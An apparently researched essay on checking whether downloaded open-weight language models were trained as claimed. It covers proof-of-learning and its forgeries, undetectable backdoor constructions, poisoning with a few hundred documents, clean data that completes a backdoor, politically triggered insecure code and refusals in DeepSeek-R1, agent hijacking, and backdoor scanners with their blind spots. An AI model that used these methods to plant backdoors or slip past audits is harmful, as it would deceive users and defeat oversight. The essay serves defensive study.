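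The difference spreads because each training step calculates its correction from the current weights. Slightly different weights lead to a slightly different correction, which adds to the difference before the next step. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, found that the distance between two runs doesn't grow exponentially, as it would if every step increased it by the same percentage. They also found that a tiny change has much less effect late in training than early on. But a hash comparison fails if even one bit of the final weights differs.

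Splitting the work among more GPUs also changes the results. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on four GPUs instead of two. Some of its predictions changed even before training started, because the GPUs added the same numbers in a different order. With the newer 4-bit arithmetic, which makes training cheaper, 18 times as many predictions changed as with 16-bit arithmetic.

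Faithfully rerunning the training on other hardware could therefore produce weights much further from the released ones than a rank-one edit would. An auditor learns almost nothing from a hash mismatch, and comparing the weights approximately doesn't help either.

### What open releases publish and what a rerun costs

Rerunning a model's training first requires the training data, which most publishers of open weights keep private. A few projects release it, including OLMo from the research institute Ai2. For the more recent Olmo Hybrid, Lambda's *Open model, open metrics* lists the architecture, training configuration, launch scripts and definitions of the data mix. Lambda, which supplied the computing power, calls the release fully reproducible. It is reproducible in the sense that someone with enough GPUs could train a very similar model, but these materials alone aren't enough to reproduce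 the weights bit for bit.

Independent checks have matched benchmark scores more often than weights. Donaghy and colleagues ran a standard test suite on Ai2's published OLMo 2 1B weights and got the published MMLU score, 26.9%. Because they downloaded the weights, this confirms the score but not the training. The Reproducible AI Initiative retrains open models and publishes its successes and failures, but its recent work includes nanoGPT, which is tiny by current standards. There seems to be no published case of an outsider retraining a full OLMo model and getting an identical weight file.

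The cost of a rerun depends on the model's size and the amount of text. OPEN-1B read 400 billion tokens in 27.8 days on 48 of NVIDIA's H100 GPUs, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At the speed that ordinary PyTorch reached on the same machines, it would have taken about four days. The table extends these figures to two other models, assuming the same efficiency and a rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour:

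| Model | Tokens | Ordinary rerun | Rerun with OPEN-1B's software |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPEN-1B | 0.4 trillion | $12,000 | $80,000 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 4 trillion | $120,000 | $800,000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18 trillion | $2 million | $13 million |

These are rough estimates, and a cluster with a faster network would lower them. The last two models weren't trained with OPEN-1B's software, so even the more expensive rerun wouldn't reproduce their released weights. Nobody outside Alibaba could attempt to rerun Qwen's training, because the data are private. A university could afford to rerun a small open model, but hardly anyone would spend millions to check one download.

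### Replaying part of the run

An auditor can save money by repeating only parts of the training. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed that the trainer save the weights at regular intervals and record which examples it used between them. These saved weights are called checkpoints. The auditor loads one checkpoint, repeats the recorded steps and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Since different hardware gives slightly different results, the auditor accepts the segment if

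‖W′ − W‖ ≤ ε

where W is the trainer's checkpoint, W′ is the auditor's result and ε is the largest distance that the auditor will tolerate.

Jia and colleagues wanted model owners to be able to prove that they had trained their models. They argued that forging a convincing training record from only the final weights would take a thief at least as much work as training a model. Other researchers soon found forgeries that took less work. *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) relies on the forger's freedom to alter the training data. According to the summary in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), the forger trains a model honestly for a few steps, then constructs examples that move the weights to those of the stolen model in a single step. The whole record takes less computation than honest training.

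For someone checking a download, the main problem with forgery is that a record can pass verification without proving which examples the trainer really used. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) points out that two records can list different examples and still lead to the same final model. A person hiding a backdoor may also be willing to do more work than honest training requires, a case that the original definition of forgery excludes.

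In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) responded with extra checks, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights or in the model's error on test data. They also measured the replay error relative to how far the weights had moved during the segment. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggested that trainers commit to their data and settings before they start, for example by publishing hashes, which would stop a forger from inventing examples afterwards. Committing to the data in advance is harder in reinforcement learning, where the model can generate new training material during training.

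None of these checks is well suited to detecting a small edit. An attacker can add a rank-one change smaller than ε without causing a visible jump in the weights or the error. Only an exact replay removes the tolerance that allows this.

### What a 1% audit catches

OPEN-1B comes with a checkpoint for every 100 steps of its 80,957-step training run, which divides the run into about 810 segments. If someone had changed the weights once, in the middle of a segment, that segment would fail an exact replay, but all the later ones would pass because they start from the changed weights.

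Replaying a random sample of segments fails for the same reason as checking a sample of tensors. An auditor who replays 1% of the segments has a 1% chance of including the bad one, and must replay 95% of them to have a 95% chance. Some versions of proof-of-learning instead replay the segments with the largest weight changes, but this is no better against an attacker who makes a small change.

A typical segment takes about 37 H100-hours to replay if the auditor's software is as efficient as the original run. Replaying eight segments would cost about $750, and replaying all of them about $80,000. Donaghy and colleagues want many volunteers to share the work, which makes sense only if the volunteers coordinate. A hundred auditors who divided the segments among themselves would be certain to find the bad one, while about 300 who each replayed a random 1% would have only a 95% chance. Other users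 would also have to trust the auditors' reports or replay the suspicious segments themselves.

An edit made after the last checkpoint is outside every segment, so the auditor could replay the entire run successfully while users download a file with a false fact in it. The training record therefore has to include the hash of the final weights, and the user has to compare the downloaded file with that hash. The comparison takes minutes at most, so it should come before any replay.

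### Finding the first step in dispute

Exact comparison is possible even between different GPUs if both parties round in the same way. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, developed a method for people who pay a company to train a model. It is "optimistic" because the client accepts the model unless an auditor challenges it. It works as follows:

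1. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds the result of each layer to 32 bits, which removes most of the differences between GPUs.
2. When a result lies close to the boundary between two 32-bit numbers, the trainer records whether it rounded up or down.
3. The auditor repeats the training on another GPU and follows the recorded choices.
4. Both hash their weights at regular intervals and combine the hashes into a Merkle tree, which has a single hash at the top that depends on all the others.
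5. If the top hashes differ, the two parties repeatedly halve the run to find the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge then has to recompute only the stretch before it.

The second step is necessary because rounding alone can make a tiny difference larger. If one GPU calculates 2.4999 and another 2.5001, rounding to whole numbers gives 2 and 3. The halving in the last step takes at most 17 rounds for a run as long as OPEN-1B's.

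Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights on three types of NVIDIA GPU when training an image model and when fine-tuning a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long with the choices recorded, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. They also list the slower high-precision arithmetic as a limitation.

The record of rounding choices is a bigger obstacle for large models. For GPT-2, it took 18 to 20 megabytes per 512-token step, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the recorded choices. Most of OPEN-1B's steps processed 4.7 million tokens. At the same storage per token, a step of that size would take about 170 gigabytes even for a model as small as GPT-2.

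A dishonest trainer could also manipulate the record. If n results are close enough to a boundary that the auditor will follow either choice, the trainer can choose among 2ⁿ slightly different models. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this isn't enough to plant a chosen backdoor, because the data and settings stay the same, but they leave a full analysis to later work. Their argument seems right for a specific false fact, since the trainer would have to keep training candidates and hope that one of them contained it.

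*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) reduces the referee's work further. A client has two or more companies run the same training job. If their results differ, the referee finds the first training step where they disagree, then the first operation within that step where they disagree, and recomputes only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model. The client gets the right result if at least one company is honest, but pays for the training at least twice. People who can download the finished model for free have no obvious reason to pay for this.

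### Software that gives the same bits

Verde uses Gensyn's RepOps, a library that performs every sum in the same order on all supported hardware. Arun and colleagues measured an overhead of about 60% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model. Donaghy and colleagues later found that OPEN-1B took 5.2 to 6.8 times as long to train with the library as with ordinary PyTorch, probably because their PyTorch version was much better optimised. The newer figure is a better guide to the slowdown in a real training run.

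Other software is faster but was built for different conditions. The comparison below uses Rhyner and colleagues' figures for NVIDIA's Megatron Core and for their own CertiSum:

| Software | When the bits stay the same | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated runs with the same configuration | 2% longer |
| RepOps, in OPEN-1B | On NVIDIA and Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
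| CertiSum | On AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, with the work split in different ways | 12% to 77% longer |

The overheads have different baselines, since CertiSum's is relative to ordinary 4-bit training. CertiSum is faster because it doesn't prescribe an order for most sums. The 4-bit numbers have so few digits that the processor can often add their products without rounding, in which case the order doesn't matter. The program checks whether each result is certain to be free of rounding and recomputes the others exactly. When the Qwen3 model was trained, 99.2% of the results needed no rounding in any order.

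So far, Rhyner and colleagues have shown matching training states over 200 steps, not a complete training run. The evidence for OPEN-1B comes from a longer run but is less independent. Engineering problems forced Gensyn to restart the run several times from earlier checkpoints, and the repeated steps gave the same hashes. Rhyner and colleagues note that Gensyn reports no replay on a different number of devices, although its method should allow one. RepOps is also proprietary. If all auditors use the trainer's own library, a fault in it will affect the original run and every replay in the same way, so a second library written by someone else would be valuable.

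Developers have their own reasons to build such software, so it is more likely to spread than if only auditors wanted it. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues worked with ByteDance on *OpGuard*, which compares runs bit by bit to find faults in large training jobs. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) presents a data loader that keeps the batches identical when the number of GPUs changes. In reinforcement learning, small numerical differences between the program that generates answers and the one that trains on them can make training unstable. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* describes a run on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model in which the two programs matched exactly, and *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) addresses the same problem when the programs split the model differently.

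Small fine-tunes are the easiest to rebuild today. Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on the same type of GPU without their special method. An adapter's publisher could therefore release the base model's commit, the training examples, the seed, the software versions and the GPU type. Anyone could then rent that type of GPU, repeat a few hundred steps and compare the hashes, probably for a few dollars. The publisher should repeat the run before release to confirm the settings produce the same file.

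### Secure hardware and zero-knowledge proofs

Some methods don't require anyone to repeat the training. Mithril, the company behind PoisonGPT, proposed a tool called AICert that would use secure hardware to connect a model to its training code and data. In such a system, the hardware hashes the program and the data, and after training it signs a statement, called an attestation, that lists those hashes and the hash of the finished weights. The user checks the signature with the hardware maker's public key and compares the hash of the weights with that of the downloaded file.

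An attestation doesn't depend on repeatable arithmetic, and the data can stay private. But the user has to trust the hardware and its maker. Srivastava and colleagues warn that all guarantees disappear if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one GPU. Side channels, such as timing or power use, can also leak information. And an attestation shows only which program ran. If that program includes a step that edits the weights, the hardware will still sign an accurate attestation, so someone has to read the code.

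Zero-knowledge proofs rely on mathematics instead of trusted hardware. The trainer produces a short proof that a calculation was correct, and anyone can check it without seeing the private data or weights. But these proofs are slow and expensive to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite an example in which proving one training step of a small image model, with 10 million parameters and 16 images, took 22 minutes. Their own method took six seconds. Arun and colleagues estimate that such proofs cost at least 10,000 times as much as the calculation itself. At that rate, a proof for OPEN-1B's training would cost over $100 million.

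*ZKPROV* (Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday, 2025) avoids most of this computation by not proving the individual training steps. The system is meant for places such as hospitals, where an authority signs an approved dataset and users want evidence that a model learned from it. Namazi et al. report generating a proof in less than a second. The proof gives statistical evidence that the model was exposed to the approved data, which could satisfy a regulator. It is much less useful against weight editing, because someone can still edit a false fact into a model after it has learned from all the approved data.

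### What a matching rebuild would prove

If an auditor replays every segment of a training run and the last hash matches the released file, then the data and code used in the replay produced the released weights. A match would rule out a secret edit, undisclosed training examples and a false claim about the base model. No other check on the weights can rule out all three. The match would not cover a quantized or fine-tuned copy unless someone also checked the quantization or fine-tuning.

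It also wouldn't show that the data were clean. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that an audit doesn't remove biases, but claim that it lets an auditor be certain which ones may be present. Somebody would have to know what is in the data to do that. OPEN-1B's dataset has 332 million documents, and reading them at one minute each would take about 3,000 years of full-time work. If its developers had unknowingly included poisoned documents, every replay would reproduce the resulting backdoor.

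Publishing the data does help once someone has a specific suspicion. If a researcher finds a web page written to poison language models, anyone can search OPEN-1B's dataset for it. Because the order of the data is fixed, they can also work out which training step used the page and compare the checkpoints saved before and after it.

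## Deciding whether to trust a publisher's authentic weights

Few publishers release enough for anyone to replay their training, so most users have to decide whether to trust the publisher. A company can download a model from the right account, verify the signature and confirm that every tensor matches, and still not know what went into the weights before the publisher signed them.

Unwanted behaviour can get into authentic weights in four ways:

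- The publisher plants a backdoor on purpose.
- The publisher trains the model to follow a political or commercial line, openly or because the law requires it.
- An employee plants a backdoor without the company's knowledge.
- An outsider poisons the data that the publisher collects, so the publisher releases a backdoor it doesn't know about.

A publisher's good reputation is some evidence against a deliberate backdoor, but much weaker evidence against a rogue employee or poisoned data. An honest publisher will at least help investigate a problem and will release a corrected model. Legally required slants are usually the easiest to find, because testers can guess the topics. A user who finds a hidden trigger can rarely tell from the weights who put it there.

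### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some models can contain backdoors that no practical amount of testing would expose, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a program for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it change a few unimportant digits in any application so that the program approves the loan.

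One of their backdoors uses digital signatures and works on any classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The company adds a small network that checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the added network overrides the classifier's normal decision. Only the holder of the private key can produce such an input, so the bank has practically no chance of finding one by sending queries.

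Having the weights helps the bank only partly. An expert who examined the network might notice the signature checker, since Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide it, but still couldn't produce an input that triggers it.

Another of their backdoors stays hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to an older method called random Fourier features, which makes decisions with the formula

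h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ)) )

The trainer draws the vectors gᵢ and the numbers bᵢ at random and fits only the weights wᵢ to the data. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector s and draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·s is close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(2π(z + ½)) = −cos(2πz), every term changes sign, and so does the decision. To tell these vectors from honest random ones, an auditor would have to solve the kind of lattice problem that underlies encryption designed to resist quantum computers.

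The dishonest trainer follows the agreed procedure in everything except the random numbers. Replaying the training would therefore reproduce the backdoor without revealing it, unless the auditor also checked where the random numbers came from. One employee who controlled the random number generator could plant the backdoor.

Fine-tuning the model doesn't reliably remove such a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues showed how to turn any network into a slightly deeper one that gives the same answers and stays unchanged under ordinary training steps.

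### What the theory means for language models

The proofs that a backdoor can be undetectable even to someone with full access to the weights cover networks quite different from the language models people download. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended them to deep networks, but only if the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. Their backdoor lets the maker find very different inputs that produce nearly the same output. They also point out that someone without the key to the 2022 cosine backdoor can manipulate the model at least as well as the key holder. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, proved a similar result for image classifiers that were already trained.

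*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) covers language models, but relies on indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so thoroughly that nobody can work out how it was written. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical. The proof also requires models without backdoors to contain scrambled parts, and a user could refuse any model that has them.

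Nobody seems to have shown a practical backdoor in an ordinary language model that provably evades every efficient test. This offers little reassurance, because a backdoor can evade all existing tests without such a proof. The theory mainly rules out a universal scanner that would work on every kind of model.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) presents a result that favours defenders when attackers can only supply poisoned training examples and can't set the weights directly. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many examples can run the same training and learn to recognise it too. In experiments on four models with seven to nine billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to reconstruct. But the defender needs inputs that are known to set off the backdoor, and a user examining an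 unfamiliar model has none, so the result is more useful after an incident than before one.

### How little poisoned text is enough

The largest published experiment on poisoned training data suggests that an outsider might need only a little of it to attack a model. Souly, Rando and colleagues (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each document contained a trigger followed by gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the trigger later made the model write gibberish.

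The attack worked with 250 documents at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. It failed with 100 documents. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need a fixed percentage of the training data, which for a large model would be an enormous amount of text.

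If the same number of poisoned documents were enough for a model trained on 18 trillion tokens, like Qwen2.5, they would make up one token in 43 million, but nobody has tested this. The experiment also put the documents straight into the training set, while a real attacker has to get them past the publisher's filters. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that switched the model's language. Gibberish is a fairly harmless result, but Souly and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger.

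These experiments mean that a backdoor in a company's authentic weights is weak evidence that the company planted it, since anyone who can publish web pages might have done so. The experiments provide no evidence about any publisher's intentions.

### Harmless data that complete a backdoor

A publisher could try to protect itself by testing each dataset before using it. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in *Homeopathic Learning* that this can fail. They told the model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists alone never answered in German. When they added 100,000 lists made for other users without the German instruction, the fine-tuned model answered in German on 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and on none of the others.

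More training doesn't explain the difference. Using twenty times as many poisoned lists, with no clean ones, produced German at most 4% of the time.

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a regression model, and a simplified version shows how clean data can help the name Michael trigger German on its own. In the poisoned lists, the number task and the name always appear together, so the data don't show which of them goes with German. Let a be the influence the model learns for the task and b the influence for the name, and suppose the task is three times as prominent. The poisoned lists require 3a + b = 1. Training favours small values, and a² + b² is smallest at a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so the name alone has little effect. The clean lists contain the same task without German, which adds the requirement 3a = 0. Then b must be 1, so the name alone is enough to produce German.

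A publisher could therefore test the poisoned lists, find no effect, approve them, and complete the backdoor by adding clean data. It has to test the finished model, as usual without knowing the trigger.

A model can also acquire hidden behaviour without an attacker. Some developers train a model on examples of bad behaviour and add an instruction asking for that behaviour, so that the model won't behave that way when the instruction is absent. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B this way on examples of cheating at tasks. When they mixed in clean examples, the share of misaligned answers under that instruction rose from 6.7% to 15.7%, while answers under an ordinary instruction stayed about as good as before. Finding such behaviour in a released model would not be evidence of bad intent, because it can be a side effect of a safety technique.

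### DeepSeek's code and politically sensitive prompts

Those backdoors were made in laboratories. The best-known evidence about a model that people actually use is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and varied one irrelevant detail, the customer. It paired each task with each of 121 customer descriptions, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet", and ran each pair five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts. It ran the open weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not affect the answers.

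When prompts didn't describe where the code would be used, 19% of the programs DeepSeek-R1 wrote had serious security flaws, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose to 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, though it often wrote a full plan for the task in its reasoning before refusing.

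The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than the headlines suggested. Each description had only 250 answers, so the rise amounts to about 20 extra flawed programs. If none of the descriptions had an effect, roughly two of the 121 would still show a rise that large by chance. CrowdStrike's broader finding is stronger evidence, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong each led to significantly less secure code. A language model graded the code and agreed with a human about whether it was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled cases.

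CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have led it to associate these groups with bad behaviour in general. This explanation seems the most plausible, because a saboteur would be unlikely to choose a trigger that foreign journalists were certain to try, or to settle for an effect of eight percentage points. The refusals, however, are so specific that DeepSeek probably trained for them, directly or through the data it chose.

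### What CAISI found

The US government tests Chinese models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. In 2025 it compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. In the security tests, VentureBeat reported, DeepSeek was 12 times as susceptible to agent hijacking, in which instructions in text that an AI agent reads while working, such as an email, take over the agent.

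The administration ordered the comparison, and MeriTalk quotes the Commerce Secretary presenting it as a triumph of American policy. That is a reason to have other testers repeat the work, but not to dismiss it. A high hijacking rate matters to anyone building an agent, whatever its cause. The cause is more likely too little security training than intent, because a publisher would have little reason to plant a weakness that every attacker can use.

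A model's slant can appear mostly in one language. In a later evaluation, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was about as heavily censored in Chinese as the most censored DeepSeek model it had tested, but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. Moonshot may have trained the model this way to comply with the law, or the model may have learned the censorship from Chinese text that was already censored. Either way, a company that tests only in English would miss most of the censorship.

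### What backdoor scanners can find

Several research groups have built programs that look for backdoors in a whole model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that needs the weights but no knowledge of the trigger. It relies on three habits of models with backdoors:

1. They memorise their poisoned training examples. The scanner prompts the model with the special markers of its chat template, which can make it repeat parts of those examples, including the trigger.
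2. A trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the answer unusually predictable. The scanner ranks candidate phrases by how strongly they do this.
3. Parts of a trigger often work too, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to look for a backdoor's trigger without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the base model's weights from the suspect's and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. Most of the result is unrelated to a backdoor, since the token rankings from two clean fine-tunes have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score with its scores in a few clean fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the token that stood out most among 49,152 was "ledger".

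Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, combines several checks to reach a verdict on each model. People who can only query a model have fewer options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tests feeding a model's answers back to it as new prompts, in case one contains the trigger for a backdoor.

| Detector | What it assumes | Backdoors found | False alarms |
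|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | The model memorised its poison, and the trigger gives a fixed answer | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | A fine-tune of a trusted base, with a trigger that contains a distinctive word | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, in a separate test |
| Tanveer | The backdoor leaves traces in the weights or the output | 4 of 5 | None of 17 called backdoored, but all 17 "suspicious" |
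| Output-to-input loops | The model can write its own trigger by accident | 2.16% of rounds | 0.17% of rounds on clean models |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) and cover models of up to 14 billion parameters. The test included only 13 clean models, so the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 21% at 95% confidence. Microsoft warns that triggers that produce varied outputs, such as insecure code in general, are harder to reconstruct.

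Khilar's method suits a suspicious fine-tune better than a publisher's own base model, because a base model usually has no earlier version to subtract. It also fails against an attacker who knows about it. When Khilar added the method's score to the training as a penalty, the backdoor still worked every time but no longer ranked first.

Tanveer's scanner never cleared a model, so it can't help a user decide what to install, though it can help an expert decide where to look. The loops have a 2.16% chance per round of finding a typical backdoor, so a tester would need about 137 rounds for a 95% chance of finding one. Testing a clean model for that many rounds would produce a false alarm about one time in five.

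Comparing the suspect model with a second model avoids some of these assumptions. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, 2026) train a public model, possibly from another family, to imitate the suspect's internal signals on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, so the second model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one. The two models then differ most on prompts near the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts by this difference and scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. For censorship in Qwen2.5-7B, the ranking scored 0.54, compared with 0.16 for a random order.

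This method works on a publisher's original model and doesn't require the backdoor to come from poisoned data. When the researchers tested Microsoft's premise on a backdoor they had built, they found only weak signs that the model had memorised the poisoned data. But their method produces a list for a person to read and doesn't decide whether the model has a backdoor. The prompts also have to include something close to the trigger.

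A clean scan should therefore change a user's mind only a little. Suppose a user thinks there is a 1% chance that a model has a backdoor. If every possible backdoor resembled those in Microsoft's test, a clean result would lower that chance to about 0.12%. If half of them were of a kind the scanner can't detect, the chance would fall only to 0.56%. A positive result is more useful, because the user can try the suggested trigger and see what the model does.

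### The dispute over Chinese models

In November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two committees of the US House of Representatives urged Congress to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. In their joint report (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026), they compare the models with equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. American phone carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked well, and removing it later took years and cost billions of dollars. The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

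*US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) gives Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the main examples of US companies using these models. They used them for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory. The chairmen drew on hearings, agency advisories and classified briefings, so outsiders can't judge all of the evidence. There seems to be no public case of a Chinese publisher deliberately planting a hidden trigger in released weights, but detectors are so poor that this is weak evidence that none exists.

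The comparison with Huawei is right about the cost of switching but misleading about the supplier's control. A network supplier maintains its equipment and sends it updates, whereas downloaded weights are a file on the user's own disk that the publisher can't change. The weights can't communicate over a network unless other software makes that possible.

The provider of a closed model has more control than the publisher of an open one, because it receives the customer's data and can replace the model at any time. Customers can only query the model, so they can't use Microsoft's scanner, compare tensors or even confirm that the model is the same as yesterday's. The signature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues can be hidden in any classifier from users who have only this access. On technical grounds, then, using a closed American model requires at least as much trust as using an open Chinese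 one.

Defenders of open weights sometimes overstate the value of being able to inspect them. Inspection finds only some backdoors, and few users try it. The stronger argument for the chairmen's proposal is legal. An American agency can sue an American provider, subpoena its records and hold it to a contract. According to CrowdStrike, Chinese law requires AI companies to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, and a government that can demand this could probably demand more.

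A ban therefore makes most sense where a foreign state would have a strong reason to interfere and a single failure could do great harm, as in weapons systems or a power grid. It is harder to justify for a contractor that uses a model offline to sort invoices. If a ban covered only models published by Chinese companies, contractors could still use nearly the same weights under an American name, because many American models are derived from Chinese ones.

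Building good alternatives, which the chairmen also recommend, would avoid some of these problems. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). More choice would help users everywhere, but an American publisher can also have a rogue employee or train on poisoned web pages.

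### Using a model without fully trusting its publisher

CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the environment where they will use it instead of relying on general benchmarks. A good test gives the model the same real tasks several times, with details changed that shouldn't matter, such as the customer's name, country or language. The tester should use the exact file that will go into service, since some behaviour appears only after quantization. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from a failure rate p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

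n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

answers for each version of the prompt. For a rise like the one in the Tibet example, from 19% to 27.2%, this gives about 410. Such a test can find a broad slant on a topic that the tester thought of. It won't find a rare trigger.

For important decisions, a second model can check the first one's answers, because a trigger planted in one model shouldn't affect an unrelated one. *SpecGuard* (2026) applies this idea while a model is running. Many systems already use a small "draft" model to predict the large model's next words, which saves time when the predictions are correct. A sudden drop in correct predictions can be a sign that a trigger has activated. But if the draft model has learned the same trigger, both models produce the same bad answer and the drop doesn't occur.

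Two models with different brand names aren't necessarily independent. CrowdStrike also tested a version of Meta's Llama that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers, and it often showed even stronger biases than R1. A lineage test on its weights would show only the Llama ancestry. Users therefore also need to know which model's answers the second model was trained on.

Narrow permissions limit the damage from triggers that nobody finds. Tanveer points out that a model can only write a request to delete a file or send a payment, and other software has to carry it out. A model that summarises documents needs no internet access, and one that writes code can work in a separate environment without passwords, where a person approves each change. Permissions don't correct a model's output, though. An isolated model can still write insecure code that someone later installs, so its code needs the same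 security tests as code from a stranger.

Users should also prepare to replace the model before anything goes wrong. Besides the fine-tuned weights, they should keep the task tests, the prompts and any fine-tuning data, which they can use to adapt another model. They should write the application so that it can call a different model, and choose an unrelated publisher's model that has already passed the same tests. Running the real workload on the replacement for a day will show which parts of the application depend on the old model's quirks.
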